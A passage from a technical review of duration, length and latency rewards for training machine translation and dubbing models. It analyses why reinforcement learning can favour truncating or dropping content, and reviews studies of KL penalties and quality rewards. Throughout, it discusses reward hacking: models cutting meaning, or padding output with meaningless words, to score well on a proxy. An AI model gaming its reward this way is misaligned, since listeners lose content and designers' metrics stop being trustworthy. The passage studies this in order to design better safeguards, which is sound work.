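$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{truncated})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{condensed})}$$

If the reference model condenses only 1% of the time, the required lead is 0.1 × log 15, or 0.27. The accurate metric provides a lead of 0.5, but the weak one provides only 0.1. With $\beta$ at 1, the required lead would be 2.7, more than either metric provides. A strong KL penalty can therefore prevent even an accurate quality reward from outweighing the reference model's tendencies.

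GX-Chen and colleagues propose a way to make rare but good outputs more likely. Among the outputs above a reward threshold, their method picks the one with the highest probability under the reference model, then adjusts the rewards so that the others become just as likely. It improved quality and variety in their tests on language and chemistry models. But applied to a duration reward alone, it would make silence as likely as a good condensation, so a translator would still need a quality score to set the threshold.

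### Two arguments about training

The formula describes where training would end if it succeeded completely. Two further arguments suggest that training may also favour cutting content before it reaches that point, though neither comes from an experiment with a duration reward.

**Stopping early is easier to learn than condensing.** To truncate a translation, a model only has to produce one token, the end marker, sooner. To condense it, the model has to find shorter wording in several places and make the pieces fit together. Stopping early may also generalise more easily from one sentence to the next, because the end marker is always the same, while a good condensation depends on the particular words.

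*Understanding and Addressing the Under-Translation Problem from the Perspective of Decoding Objective* (2024) offers some indirect support. In the translation models it examines, the low probability of the end marker is mainly what keeps a model from stopping before the translation is complete. To prevent omissions, the logarithm of that probability would have to fall in proportion to the number of words left untranslated. It falls more slowly, so the penalty for stopping is too small when many words are missing, and a reward for brevity would further offset it.

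Reinforcement learning can also only strengthen outputs that the model produces. If the reference model truncates 15% of the time, a group of 16 outputs has a 93% chance of containing at least one truncated translation. If it condenses 0.1% of the time, the chance that the group contains a condensed translation is below 2%. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a similar dependence on what a model can already do. Training with a length penalty produced an accurate, brief model when it began from a checkpoint saved after 50,000 steps of earlier training. It failed when it began from the 5,000-step checkpoint, because the model had not yet learned to produce correct answers of medium length.

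Early differences in probability can also grow. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealised policy that chooses among complete outputs and has no KL penalty. The logarithm of the ratio between two outputs changes at a rate of

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $p$ is an output's current probability and $a$ is its advantage, here without the division by the standard deviation. In the worked example, the condensed and truncated translations both have an advantage of 0.28 at the start. Because the truncated one is more likely, its lead grows. In an experiment on a grid with several equally rewarded regions, Sinha and colleagues found that GRPO concentrated on one of them.

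In the earlier result, equally rewarded outputs keep their ratio because the KL penalty pulls it back towards its original value as training approaches the optimum. With a weak penalty or none, the output that starts ahead may end up with all the probability. A real language model uses the same parameters for all outputs, so the equation cannot predict its behaviour precisely.

In ByteDance's experiment, ending the text early probably caused only some of the shortening, and most of it seems to have come from the delivery. The argument would also apply to a model that wrote the whole text but stopped the audio early.

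**When durations vary, a safety margin raises the expected reward.** A speech model does not say the same words at exactly the same speed each time. If a translation's duration follows a normal distribution with an average of 5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, half of the attempts exceed a 5-second limit, and the expected duration reward is about 0.94. With the same standard deviation, the expected reward is 0.97 at an average of 4.8 seconds and 0.999 at 4.2 seconds. It rises because fewer attempts exceed the limit, even though a one-sided limit gives no extra reward to an attempt for being further below it.

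The strength of this effect depends on $\beta$. Shortening the average from 4.8 to 4.2 seconds gains 0.03, which multiplies the odds by only 1.35 at $\beta$ = 0.1 but by more than ten trillion at $\beta$ = 0.001. In either case, the incentive nearly disappears once the average is two standard deviations below the limit, which in this example is 4.2 seconds, or 16% under. A safety margin might therefore explain a modest undershoot, but not why a policy would keep shortening its output towards silence.

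### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses the underlying problem more generally. In its model, people value several features of the world, but resources are limited, so increasing one feature eventually means reducing another. An agent maximises a proxy that covers only some of these features. The paper proves that if the process settles at a stable state, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could reduce one of those features further and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy counts.

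Their example is a recommendation system with four valued features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best result is therefore 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and the other two can fall to zero, optimising the proxy raises revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each but lowers the total to about 14. In their simulation, the true value rises at first and then falls.

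For a translator, the valued features include the meaning conveyed and the time saved, and training on duration alone leaves out meaning. But the proof requires a proxy reward that keeps rising with each feature it counts. Under a one-sided limit, the reward stops rising once the speech fits within the limit. Cutting more content then adds no reward, so the theorem does not predict that all content will disappear. A penalty for every second meets the requirement, and in the worked example it leads to silence, as the theorem would suggest.

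The assumption of a trade-off also holds only in part, because a wordy translation can become shorter without losing meaning. This resembles the early phase of the recommendation example, when the true value is still rising. Once the wording is as tight as possible, saving more time requires cutting content or speaking faster.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result: under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level. This requires at least one feature missing from the proxy to be able to fall low enough. A translator cannot leave out more than the whole message, so the loss to the listener may be serious but is limited. Both results also assume that the agent fully maximises the proxy, whereas a KL penalty stops the policy before that point.

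Their remedies are to hold constant the features that the proxy omits, or to let people revise the proxy as problems appear. Adding a quality reward after a duration-only experiment is a simple example of revision. But the new proxy still omits some features, so the problem may shift to those. ByteDance's combined reward, for example, may have omitted delivery.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a similar conclusion by adapting a 1991 economic model by Holmström and Milgrom, in which employees shift effort towards tasks their employer can measure. They prove that an AI system with a fixed budget of effort devotes no more than the ideal amount, and usually less, to any aspect of quality that its evaluation does not measure. The result depends on the aspects competing for the same resource, although they call it inevitable. Meaning and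 brevity compete for speaking time, but clear pronunciation may not compete with either.

A proxy can fail even if it includes every valued feature. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to such proxies and finds conditions under which optimising them can still be catastrophic. The worked example shows a mild version of this problem, since its quality score covers meaning but measures it badly, giving a truncated translation 0.8.

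### When a proxy can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a precise test for whether a proxy is vulnerable. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies such that the proxy scores the second higher while the true reward scores it lower:

$$\tilde{J}(\pi_1) < \tilde{J}(\pi_2) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi_1) > J(\pi_2)$$

Here $\tilde{J}$ and $J$ are the average proxy reward and the average true reward. In their example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the proxy counts only the attic, it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is better, so the proxy is hackable. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, it never scores a worse plan above a better one. Leaving something out therefore does not always make a proxy hackable when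 the robot has only a few fixed plans to choose from.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can choose actions at random and every such policy is possible, a proxy is safe from hacking only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. But for any finite set of policies that behave differently, there is a safe proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward and doesn't give them all the same reward.

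The Time Compliance Reward fails the test even under generous assumptions. A policy that condenses the translation 95% of the time and gives the full, overlong version 5% of the time averages a duration reward of 0.98, while a policy that always truncates earns 1. Yet the first policy would serve almost any listener better. A policy that always condenses would not provide a counterexample, because it would earn the same duration reward as truncating and the definition requires a strict difference.

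The general theorem does not strictly apply to language models. It assumes a finite set of situations, which a maximum output length provides, and a set of policies broad enough to allow small, independent changes in every situation. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are possible beginnings of a text, so it cannot make all those changes independently. The duration reward can still be hacked, because the definition of hacking requires only two policies, and a translator could plausibly learn something close to either of those above.

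The test also has limited practical value for choosing between rewards, because a combination of duration and quality is almost certainly hackable too. No metric ranks translations exactly as listeners would. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking. Whether hacking occurs depends on how likely training is to find the bad policy, which in turn depends on the reference model and the KL penalty.

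### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

A KL penalty is good at keeping very improbable outputs improbable. ByteDance's duration reward lies between −1 and 1, so at $\beta$ = 0.1 it can multiply an output's probability by at most e<sup>20</sup>, or about 485 million. A string of nonsense with a reference probability of one in a trillion would still appear less than once in a thousand outputs. But the penalty would do little to stop a truncated translation with a reference probability of 15% from becoming more common.

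Because the reward cannot exceed 1, it also rules out a more extreme failure. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies proxies whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. A policy can then raise its average reward arbitrarily high by producing a few outputs with enormous scores, with almost no divergence from the reference model and no gain in true value.

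Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise the true value without limit when the proxy's errors are light-tailed. The proof assumes that true value has no upper bound and is unrelated to those errors. It therefore does not cover a duration reward for translation, where quality has a ceiling and the errors are closely related to content, because outputs that leave things out are more likely to fit the time.

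Changing the strength of the penalty cannot correct the error either. The table returns to the duration reward alone.

| $\beta$ | Full | Condensed | Truncated | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 13% | 20% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 32% | 48% | 16% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 33% | 50% | 17% |

A strong penalty preserves most of the content because it leaves most translations too long. Weakening the penalty brings more translations within the time limit but removes more of the content. In every row, the truncated translation is 1.5 times as likely as the condensed one, as in the reference model.

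The protection may also be weaker than the nominal value of $\beta$ suggests. *Seed LiveInterpret 2.0* divides each reward by its standard deviation across a batch of training examples. In the worked example, the standard deviation starts at 0.18, so the division makes reward differences 5.5 times larger, which has the same effect as reducing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.018. As more outputs fit the limit, their rewards become more alike, so the standard deviation shrinks and the division enlarges the remaining differences even more.

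The divergence target that ByteDance's team used to adjust $\beta$ limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. In the example, a target of 1.5 would allow the mixture of condensed, truncated and silent outputs, whose divergence is 1.2, but not a policy that always condenses, whose divergence is 2.3.

Designers can steer a model away from cutting content by scoring content or by changing the reference model. If the reference model had been trained on many condensed translations and few incomplete ones, the same duration reward would mostly make condensed translations more common. Deng and colleagues' translator had this kind of start, because it learned from examples with matched durations before reinforcement learning began.

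## Experiments in dubbing and subtitle translation

Four studies tested length rewards in text and speech systems for dubbing and subtitling, where the output must fit fixed time slots. One team rewarded length alone, and its translations got worse. The other three teams added some check on quality, and their translations lost little or no content by the measures they used.

### Training on phoneme counts alone

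The closest parallel to ByteDance's duration-only run used an older kind of translation model. In *Isometric Neural Machine Translation using Phoneme Count Ratio Reward-based Reinforcement Learning*, Mhaskar, Shah and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on about 39 million sentence pairs to translate English into Hindi for dubbing. They counted phonemes instead of syllables because Hindi words can be divided into syllables in several ways, although they accept that syllables correlate better with duration.

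Their reward depends only on the number of phonemes in the source, $n_s$, and in the translation, $n_t$:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1-\delta \le n_s/n_t \le 1+\delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In each round, the model translates all the English training sentences. A program discards every translation with a reward of 0, and the model trains on the rest. The team repeats the filtering and training with a smaller $\delta$ before starting the next round. Unlike GRPO, this method doesn't directly make bad outputs less probable, because it trains only on the accepted translations. The filter doesn't check their meaning.

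The table compares the model before and after these rounds. Compliance is the percentage of sentences with a phoneme ratio within 20% of 1.

| Test set | Compliance | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film subtitles | 38.85 → 72.14 | 42.25 → 32.73 | 0.76 → 0.71 |
| Conversation | 49.76 → 83.23 | 26.83 → 24.55 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
| FLoRes (mixed topics) | 73.81 → 91.30 | 36.59 → 34.31 | 0.72 → 0.71 |
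| General text | 81.93 → 92.38 | 27.94 → 27.26 | 0.70 → 0.70 |

BLEU fell on all four sets, and it fell least where most translations already complied. But the loss doesn't depend only on how much the length changed. Compliance rose by about 33 points on both film subtitles and conversation, while BLEU fell by 9.5 points on film subtitles and only 2.3 on conversation.

The drop in BLEU probably overstates the loss in quality. The reference translations had not been shortened to match, and BLEU also penalizes short output. If a system's output is 10% shorter than the references overall, its score is multiplied by about 0.89. BLEURT and COMET, which penalize differences in wording less, also fell on the film subtitles, with COMET dropping from 83.93 to 80.05.

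The study also lacks a control run that repeats the training without the phoneme filter. A model that trains repeatedly on its own translations may get worse regardless of their length. Before the phoneme rounds began, ordinary fine-tuning of the public model only on English–Hindi pairs had already lowered BLEU on a general-text test set from 32.57 to 27.94. The phoneme rounds lowered it by less than one further point.

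Mhaskar and colleagues give an example of missing content. After the phoneme rounds, the model translated the English line "Sorry Murph, Go back to bed." into Hindi that means roughly "Sorry, Murph, on the bed". Hindi puts the verb last, so stopping early removed the instruction.

The team counted 12 phonemes in the English, 18 in the truncated Hindi and 24 in a complete translation. The truncated version therefore has a ratio of 0.67, which is still outside the 20% band and would earn no reward. The model seems to have learned a general tendency to stop early and applied it even where it earned no reward. This fits the argument that stopping early generalises more easily than condensing, but it is one example, and the team did not count how often such truncation occurred.

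To repair the damage, the team used a KL penalty in the final round of training only. It penalised the model for giving each token a different probability from the one the reference model gave. The reference model, or teacher, was the translator as it stood before the phoneme rounds.

On film subtitles, BLEU recovered about half its loss, reaching 37.70, and BLEURT recovered to 0.73. Compliance fell to 58.92, losing 40% of its earlier gain. One would expect this effect from a KL penalty towards a wordy reference model.

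### Syllable budgets for different languages

Languages convey different amounts of meaning per syllable, which a fixed ratio of phonemes or syllables does not account for. *HOMURA*, by Cui and colleagues, translates Chinese video speech into English, German and Spanish, and adjusts for this difference using 2011 measurements by the linguists Pellegrino, Coupé and Marsico. The expected ratio in the table is the number of target-language syllables needed to convey what one Mandarin syllable conveys.

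| Language | Syllables per second | Information per syllable | Expected ratio | Leading models' ratio | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 5.18 | 0.94 | 1.00 | – | – |
| English | 6.19 | 0.91 | 1.03 | 1.35 | 0.8–0.9 |
| German | 5.97 | 0.79 | 1.19 | 1.59 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Spanish | 7.82 | 0.63 | 1.49 | 1.84 | 1.0–1.1 |

A Spanish translation needs about 50% more syllables than the Mandarin original, but Spanish speakers also produce about 50% more syllables per second than Mandarin speakers. At these average rates, a complete Spanish translation would take 99% of the original time. The training target is still far below the expected ratio because the team lowered all three targets to leave a margin for fast speech and for synchronisation with the picture.

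The Spanish target is the most demanding of the three. Its midpoint is 70% of the expected ratio, compared with 80% for German and 83% for English, although Cui and colleagues describe the pressure as comparable across languages. They calculate that a Spanish translation with the same number of syllables as its Mandarin source would lose about a third of the information. An equal syllable count is the lower end of their target, and the same calculation gives a 26% loss at the upper end. A skilful condensation carries more meaning per syllable than the average Spanish assumed in the calculation, but a target this low probably still requires some omission.

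The English target has better support. When a synthesiser read the translations aloud, *HOMURA*'s English lasted a median of 1.02 times the time budget, so slightly more than half of its lines still overran, most of them presumably by little. Leading models given an explicit syllable limit in their instructions ran to 1.13 times the budget. The team did not run the same test for German or Spanish.

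### The rewards in HOMURA

The trained model is Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters. Its reward gives equal weight to length and quality. Within the target band the length reward is 1, and outside it the reward is

$$R_{\text{len}} = \exp(-300\,d^2), \qquad d = \max\big(|\rho - L|,\ |\rho - U|\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the number of syllables in the translation divided by the number in the source, and $L$ and $U$ are the lower and upper limits of the band. The team describes this as a soft penalty, but the printed formula measures the distance to the farther limit. For English, a ratio just below 0.8 is therefore already 0.1 away from 0.9, and its reward drops from 1 to about 0.05. If the code measures the distance to the nearer limit instead, the reward falls off gradually, to 0.47 at a ratio of 0.75.

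The team reduces the lower limit, $L$, for sources shorter than average. With limits of 0.8 and 0.9, a six-syllable source allows only a five-syllable translation, because one syllable changes the ratio by a sixth. If the average source has 12 syllables, the adjusted lower limit is 0.60, which allows translations of four or five syllables. In a comparison of training curves, training was steadier with this adjustment than with fixed limits. However, the adjustment allows only shorter translations, so the extra freedom favours cutting.

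The team built two versions of the quality reward. In the first, a separate language model translates the output back into Chinese. A program then converts the back-translation and the source into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and measures how similar the two lists are. If the output omits a clause, the back-translation will lack it too, so the similarity should fall. The team caps this score at 0.8, so a loss of meaning doesn't lower the score if the similarity stays above 0.8. A language model also judges whether the output is grammatical and readable, which discourages telegram style.

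The second version uses a larger model that the team trained as a judge. The judge reasons through a back-translation and gives a score of 1 only if the translation keeps the core information and is well written. Replacing this judge with a general-purpose model made little difference to the results.

### Did HOMURA keep the content?

To test their translators, Cui and colleagues built Sand-Glass, a set of 1,000 segments, averaging 2.5 seconds, from Chinese videos about games, films, travel, animation and general knowledge. For each segment, a program extracts the core events (the main verb and the nouns, names and numbers that go with it) and checks whether a back-translation preserves them. The table gives the share of English translations that passed this check, along with human ratings out of 5.

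| System | Within target | Core events kept | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no limit | No | 0.947 | 4.96 | 5.00 |
| GPT-5, limit in its instructions | No | 0.928 | 4.42 | 4.87 |
| GPT-5, best of several lengths | Yes | 0.906 | 4.71 | 4.80 |
| *HOMURA*, similarity reward | Yes | 0.914 | 4.91 | 4.83 |
| *HOMURA*, trained judge | Yes | 0.925 | 4.85 | 4.93 |

*HOMURA*'s translations lost some content, but much less than a model that broke off its sentences would have lost. The human ratings are better evidence than the core-event check, because the check and the quality reward both rely on back-translation. A model could learn wording that translates back well but serves viewers less well. But most of the ratings are close to the maximum, so they may miss small differences.

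The team collected human ratings only for English. On the core-event check, the version with the trained judge scored 2.2 points below unconstrained GPT-5 in English, 3.3 in German and 4.1 in Spanish. The gap is larger in languages where the target is further below the expected ratio. Because GPT-5 is a different model, a comparison with Qwen3-8B before training would show more directly how much the length reward lowered the scores.

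*HOMURA*'s advantage over prompting is partly specific to this kind of material. On WMT24pp, a general translation test set, 86.8% of its outputs fell within the target, compared with 84.8% for GPT-5 when prompted with a length limit and 89.6% for GPT-5 when choosing among several lengths.

### Training without a KL penalty

The team also tested one of the theory's less intuitive predictions by training versions with different KL penalties. Every version met the English target.

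| $\beta$ | Core events kept | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.914 | 0.700 |
| 0.01 | 0.874 | 0.708 |
| 0.05 | 0.879 | 0.711 |

Removing the penalty raised the core-event preservation score by 3.5 to 4 points. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the reference model's wordiness. A policy that has to stay close to that model makes small deletions, while one trained without the penalty can restructure the whole sentence. This agrees with the earlier worked example, in which the penalty discouraged consistent condensing.

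With 1,000 test segments, random selection of segments would rarely produce a gap this large, but differences between training runs might. COMETKiwi scores also moved slightly in the opposite direction. Every run included the quality reward, so the experiment doesn't suggest that removing the penalty would be safe with a length reward alone, where nothing else would discourage omission.

### The claimed limit of compression

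Cui and colleagues also asked how short a translation can get before it loses its meaning. They replaced the target band with a reward that was supposed to encourage ever shorter translations, and kept the quality reward. The model's translations settled at syllable ratios between 0.46 and 0.49, with 0.485 in the run they report in detail. They call this a "compression wall" and suggest about 0.49 is the practical limit for translating Chinese into English.

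The reward for length in this experiment was

$$R = \min\big(\cos(\theta\rho),\ 0\big)$$

The cosine is positive while $\theta\rho$ is less than $\pi/2$, and the min function replaces every positive value with 0. Every ratio below $\pi/(2\theta)$ therefore earns the highest possible reward, 0, and the model gains nothing by shortening further. The team does not report the value of $\theta$, which determines this threshold.

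| $\theta$ | Full reward below a ratio of | Lowest reward at a ratio of |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.57 |
| $\pi$ | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.79 |

If $\theta$ was $\pi$, a natural choice, the length reward stopped encouraging compression at 0.50. A policy that kept a small safety margin below that threshold would end up where *HOMURA* did. In that case, the supposed limit of the language would be a threshold the designers had chosen.

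This explanation is hard to reconcile with the printed formula. With $\theta = \pi$, the reward is lowest at a ratio of 1 and rises again for longer outputs, so a translation with a ratio of 1.35 scores −0.45 and one with a ratio of 1 scores −1. A model that began with wordy translations would then learn to make many of them longer. Either the run started from a model that was already concise, or the team used a different formula.

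The formula may contain a misprint, with "min" in place of "max". If so, the length reward would keep rising as the translation got shorter, as the team's description suggests, and only the quality reward would stop the model from cutting further. The stopping point would then depend on the weights, as it does with a fixed penalty per token, and doubling the weight on length would make translations shorter. The team reports the same range for every reward configuration but doesn't say whether the configurations differed in $\theta$ or in the weights. Without that information, it is unclear whether the range reflects a limit of English or results from the reward.

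The team's second argument comes from runs with fixed target bands:

| Target | Final ratio | Core events kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.808 | 0.914 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.559 | 0.856 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 0.481 | 0.816 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 0.558 | 0.819 |
| No band | 0.485 | 0.811 |

With a target band of 0.3 to 0.4, the model ended at 0.558, and the team says that its translations lost coherence. The published scores don't show a collapse, and this run kept slightly more core events (0.819) than the run without a band (0.811).

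The length reward is a simpler explanation for why this run missed its target. At a ratio of 0.558, the reward for a band of 0.3 to 0.4 is about two billionths by the printed formula, or 0.0006 if the distance is to the nearer edge of the band. A reward that small would have done almost nothing to shorten the model's typical output. Training could still have succeeded if enough of the model's attempts had fallen inside the band by chance, but translations that short were probably rare. A wider band, or one that the team lowered in stages, would have been a fairer test of how short the translations could get.

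Compression clearly removes content. The share of core events kept fell by about 2.3 points per 0.1 of ratio between ratios of 0.81 and 0.56, and by about 5 points per 0.1 between 0.56 and 0.48. The second rate is uncertain because two runs that both ended at 0.56 differed by almost as much as the whole drop from 0.56 to 0.48. None of the runs in the table finished below 0.48, so their scores are weak evidence of what happens beyond the proposed wall.

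Individual sentences can have lower ratios. One of the paper's examples is a 12-syllable Chinese sentence that says two people's relationship is growing ever closer. *HOMURA* can translate it as "Their bond grows closer", which has five syllables (the paper counts six) and a ratio of 0.42. The translation is grammatical and conveys the main point. How far a translation can shrink depends on how wordy its source is, so any average limit would apply only to similar material.

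### Combining wording and timing in speech

*DuraS2ST* controls audio as well as wording. Deng and colleagues designed it to first write a plan that compares alternative wordings by their length in phonemes. It then produces the translation as a single stream, with one text token before every four audio tokens.

Its duration reward depends on the gap $\delta$ between the number of audio tokens and the target number, as a fraction of the target:

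$$R_{\text{dur}} = \frac{\log\sigma(m/2) - \log\sigma(-2.5)}{\log\sigma(2.5) - \log\sigma(-2.5)}, \qquad m = \text{clip}\left(\frac{0.05-\delta}{0.02},\ -5,\ 5\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The reward is 0.93 for speech of exactly the right length, 0.75 for a gap of 5%, 0.43 for 10% and 0 for 15% or more, whether the speech is too long or too short. A model therefore gets no duration reward for an omission that leaves the speech 15% short. It can still omit a clause and speak the rest more slowly, so the duration reward needs to be combined with a second reward that measures meaning.

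That paired reward is the sum of BLEU and COMETKiwi. Both metrics score the text tokens in the stream, not the audio. A format gate sets all the rewards to zero if the output's sections are missing or out of order, or if anything follows the end of the speech. A well-formed translation with half its content missing would still pass the gate.

*DuraS2ST* also changes how training assigns credit. Standard GRPO gives every token the same advantage, so a good plan would be penalized if the speech after it ran too long. *DuraS2ST* applies the quality advantage to all tokens but the duration advantage only to the speech stage. Training therefore does not directly push the model to shorten the planning text, where it considers its wording. This protection may be incomplete, because the speech stage also contains text tokens, and the published rule appears to apply the duration advantage to the whole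 stage.

| Direction and training | Within 20% of source duration | Text BLEU | Speech BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese, original model | 48.7% | 27.57 | 26.92 | 0.821 |
| English to Chinese, after supervised training | 99.3% | 30.46 | 29.39 | 0.828 |
| English to Chinese, after reinforcement learning | 99.7% | 31.47 | 30.43 | 0.834 |
| Chinese to English, original model | 30.5% | 24.14 | 23.09 | 0.740 |
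| Chinese to English, after supervised training | 93.0% | 25.99 | 23.76 | 0.790 |
| Chinese to English, after reinforcement learning | 93.4% | 28.71 | 25.88 | 0.794 |

Quality and timing improved together, the opposite of what happened in ByteDance's duration-only run. But most of the timing improvement came from supervised training. When reinforcement learning began, nearly all the translations were already close to the right length, so cutting content could raise the duration reward very little.

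The rise in BLEU after reinforcement learning is also weaker evidence than it looks, because BLEU was part of the reward. COMET, which was not part of the reward, rose by only 0.004 to 0.006. COMETKiwi rose by just 0.001 in each direction, even though it was part of the reward. The model may have learned mainly to choose words that appear in reference translations. Six human raters scored how well the translations preserved meaning, and their average rose from 4.13 to 4.73 out of 5 for Chinese to English but fell from 4.53 to 4.33 for English to Chinese. Each average comes from only about ten samples, since 160 samples were divided among eight systems and two directions.

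Two Chinese-to-English results are consistent with a small loss of content. COMETKiwi fell from 0.740 for the original model to 0.699 after supervised training, even though BLEU and COMET rose. The gap between text BLEU and speech BLEU also widened, from 1.1 points to 2.2 after supervised training and 2.8 after reinforcement learning. Unclear speech or unspoken words could explain this gap, as with Kimi-Audio's larger one. The reward would detect neither problem, because it does not compare the audio with the text.

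The supervised examples had no separate check for omissions. A language model wrote five translations of each utterance in different styles, with instructions not to add or remove facts. A synthesiser read them at between half and twice the natural speed to fit the source's timing, so the examples could teach the model being trained to change its speaking rate as well as its wording. A program then kept the best-timed version if it was intelligible and matched the speaker's voice, without scoring how faithful the translation was.

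In the one published ablation of the rewards, Deng and colleagues skipped the supervised stage and trained the original model with and without the duration reward. For English to Chinese, the average error in duration was 26% with the reward and 57% without it. For Chinese to English, the difference was much smaller, at 35% and 39%. The share of translations within 20% of the source duration did not improve over the original model in either direction. This may be because the reward does not favor smaller errors over larger ones when both exceed 20%, and more than half of the original model's translations missed by more than that. The ablation measured only timing, and the team reports no run with duration as the sole reward.

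### Choosing between translations of each line

Streaming companies translate whole scenes at once, which adds the risk that a model will skip a line. In *Fine-grained Video Dubbing Duration Alignment with Segment Supervised Preference Optimization*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on subtitles from the Chinese platform Youku, with 35 lines in each input. Their method, SSPO, generates 20 translations of each line, then discards duplicates and the 20% that score lowest on two quality metrics. From the rest, it selects the best-timed and worst-timed translations and trains the model to make the best-timed one more probable relative to the worst-timed one.

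The timing penalty is $e^{d} - 1$ for a translation that is $d$ seconds too long and $d$ for one that is $d$ seconds too short. A translation one second too long gets a penalty of 1.72, and one that is a second too short gets a penalty of 1, so the method favors shorter translations when it can't match the time exactly. With the largest of the three models tested, the share of English lines that ran more than a tenth of a second longer than the Chinese fell from 60% to 41%, while the share that ran more than a tenth of a second shorter rose from 20% to 34%.

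Professional translators compared the model's translations from before and after this training. On accuracy, they preferred the new version in 23% of the Chinese-to-English scenes and the old one in 29%. From Spanish to Chinese, where a good fit usually requires longer text, they preferred the new version in 27% and the old one in 24%. Cui, Huang and colleagues accept that shortening loses some information, and the direction of these results is consistent with that. But with 200 scenes per comparison, differences of this size could easily be chance.

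When the team updated all the model's weights without constraint, only 81% of its English lines were in the required format, and the failures included lines the model had left out. A KL penalty on each token raised the figure to 97%, and training only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, raised it to 99.8%. Both methods made the timing slightly worse. These results are consistent with *HOMURA*'s finding that a KL penalty can make a model lose content, because the two experiments measured different things. Here, the penalty helped the model preserve the structure of a 35-line answer, which the reference model already handled well. In *HOMURA*, it hindered the rewording of single sentences, which the reference model made too long.

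The same team also trained a model with PPO, using duration as the only reward and a KL constraint on the updates. This reduced the timing penalty by about a quarter, less than SSPO did. The team published only timing scores for this model, so it can't serve as a second test of ByteDance's result in a modern language model.

### Which safeguards the teams tested separately

| Safeguard | Comparison | Result |
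|---|---|---|
| Two-sided length band | Mhaskar and colleagues used it without a quality reward | Quality fell |
| Return to the earlier model's probabilities | With and without a teacher | About half the lost BLEU recovered, with less compliance |
| No KL penalty | *HOMURA* with three values of $\beta$ | More core events kept at zero |
| KL penalty or LoRA | Cui, Huang and colleagues with and without each | Far fewer malformed or missing lines |
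| Quality reward | None in *HOMURA* or *DuraS2ST* | Unknown |
| Quality filter on candidates | None in SSPO | Unknown |
| Format gate and separate credit for duration | None in *DuraS2ST* | Unknown |

Theory supports the quality reward more than any other safeguard, and *HOMURA* and *DuraS2ST* both rely on it, but neither was tested without it. Their results show that a translator can meet a tight length limit and keep most of the content when a quality reward is present. It is unclear how much of this is due to the reward, because *DuraS2ST* also started with well-timed examples and *HOMURA* with a capable general-purpose model. This would be easier to test in *HOMURA*, where setting the quality weight to zero and leaving everything else unchanged would show how much content the translator drops when trained on the length reward alone.

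## Experiments with rewards for low delay in live translation

Designers of live translation systems often use a latency reward, which depends on when each part of the output arrives, whereas a duration reward depends on how long the output lasts.

A translator can reduce its delay by committing to words before it has heard enough, producing trivial words early, or leaving content out. Omission helps most in speech, because a voice has to finish one sentence before starting the next, so dropping a clause lets later sentences start sooner. Text output doesn't have this constraint, and in the best-documented case of a text translator exploiting a latency reward, the translator added meaningless words rather than leaving words out.

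### How output length changes a delay score

The most common measure of delay, average lagging (AL), compares the system with an imaginary translator who starts immediately and keeps an even pace until the speaker stops:

$$\text{AL} = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{\tau}\left(d_i - (i-1)\,\frac{T}{N}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the amount of source speech the system had received when it produced word $i$, and $T$ is the duration of the whole source. The imaginary translator spreads $N$ words evenly over that time. The average covers the words up to $\tau$, the first word the system produces after receiving the whole source.

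The choice of $N$ affects which systems the metric favours. In the original definition, $N$ was the number of words in the system's own output. Ma, Dousti and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *SimulEval*, a toolkit for testing live translators, that this favours systems that stop too early, for instance because they mistake a long pause for the end of the speech. They set $N$ to the length of the reference translation instead. Papi, Gaido and colleagues (2022) then showed in *Over-Generation Cannot Be Rewarded* that the new version favours systems that produce too many words. Their length-adaptive average lagging (LAAL) uses the greater of the two lengths.

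Suppose a source lasts ten seconds and its reference translation has ten words. A complete translation starts after two seconds and adds a word every second. The table gives the scores in seconds for this translation and four worse ones. If an output ends before the source, the average covers every word in the output.

| Output | Words | AL, own length | AL, reference length | LAAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
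| Complete translation | 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| First half only, then silence | 5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Every second word, at its usual time | 5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
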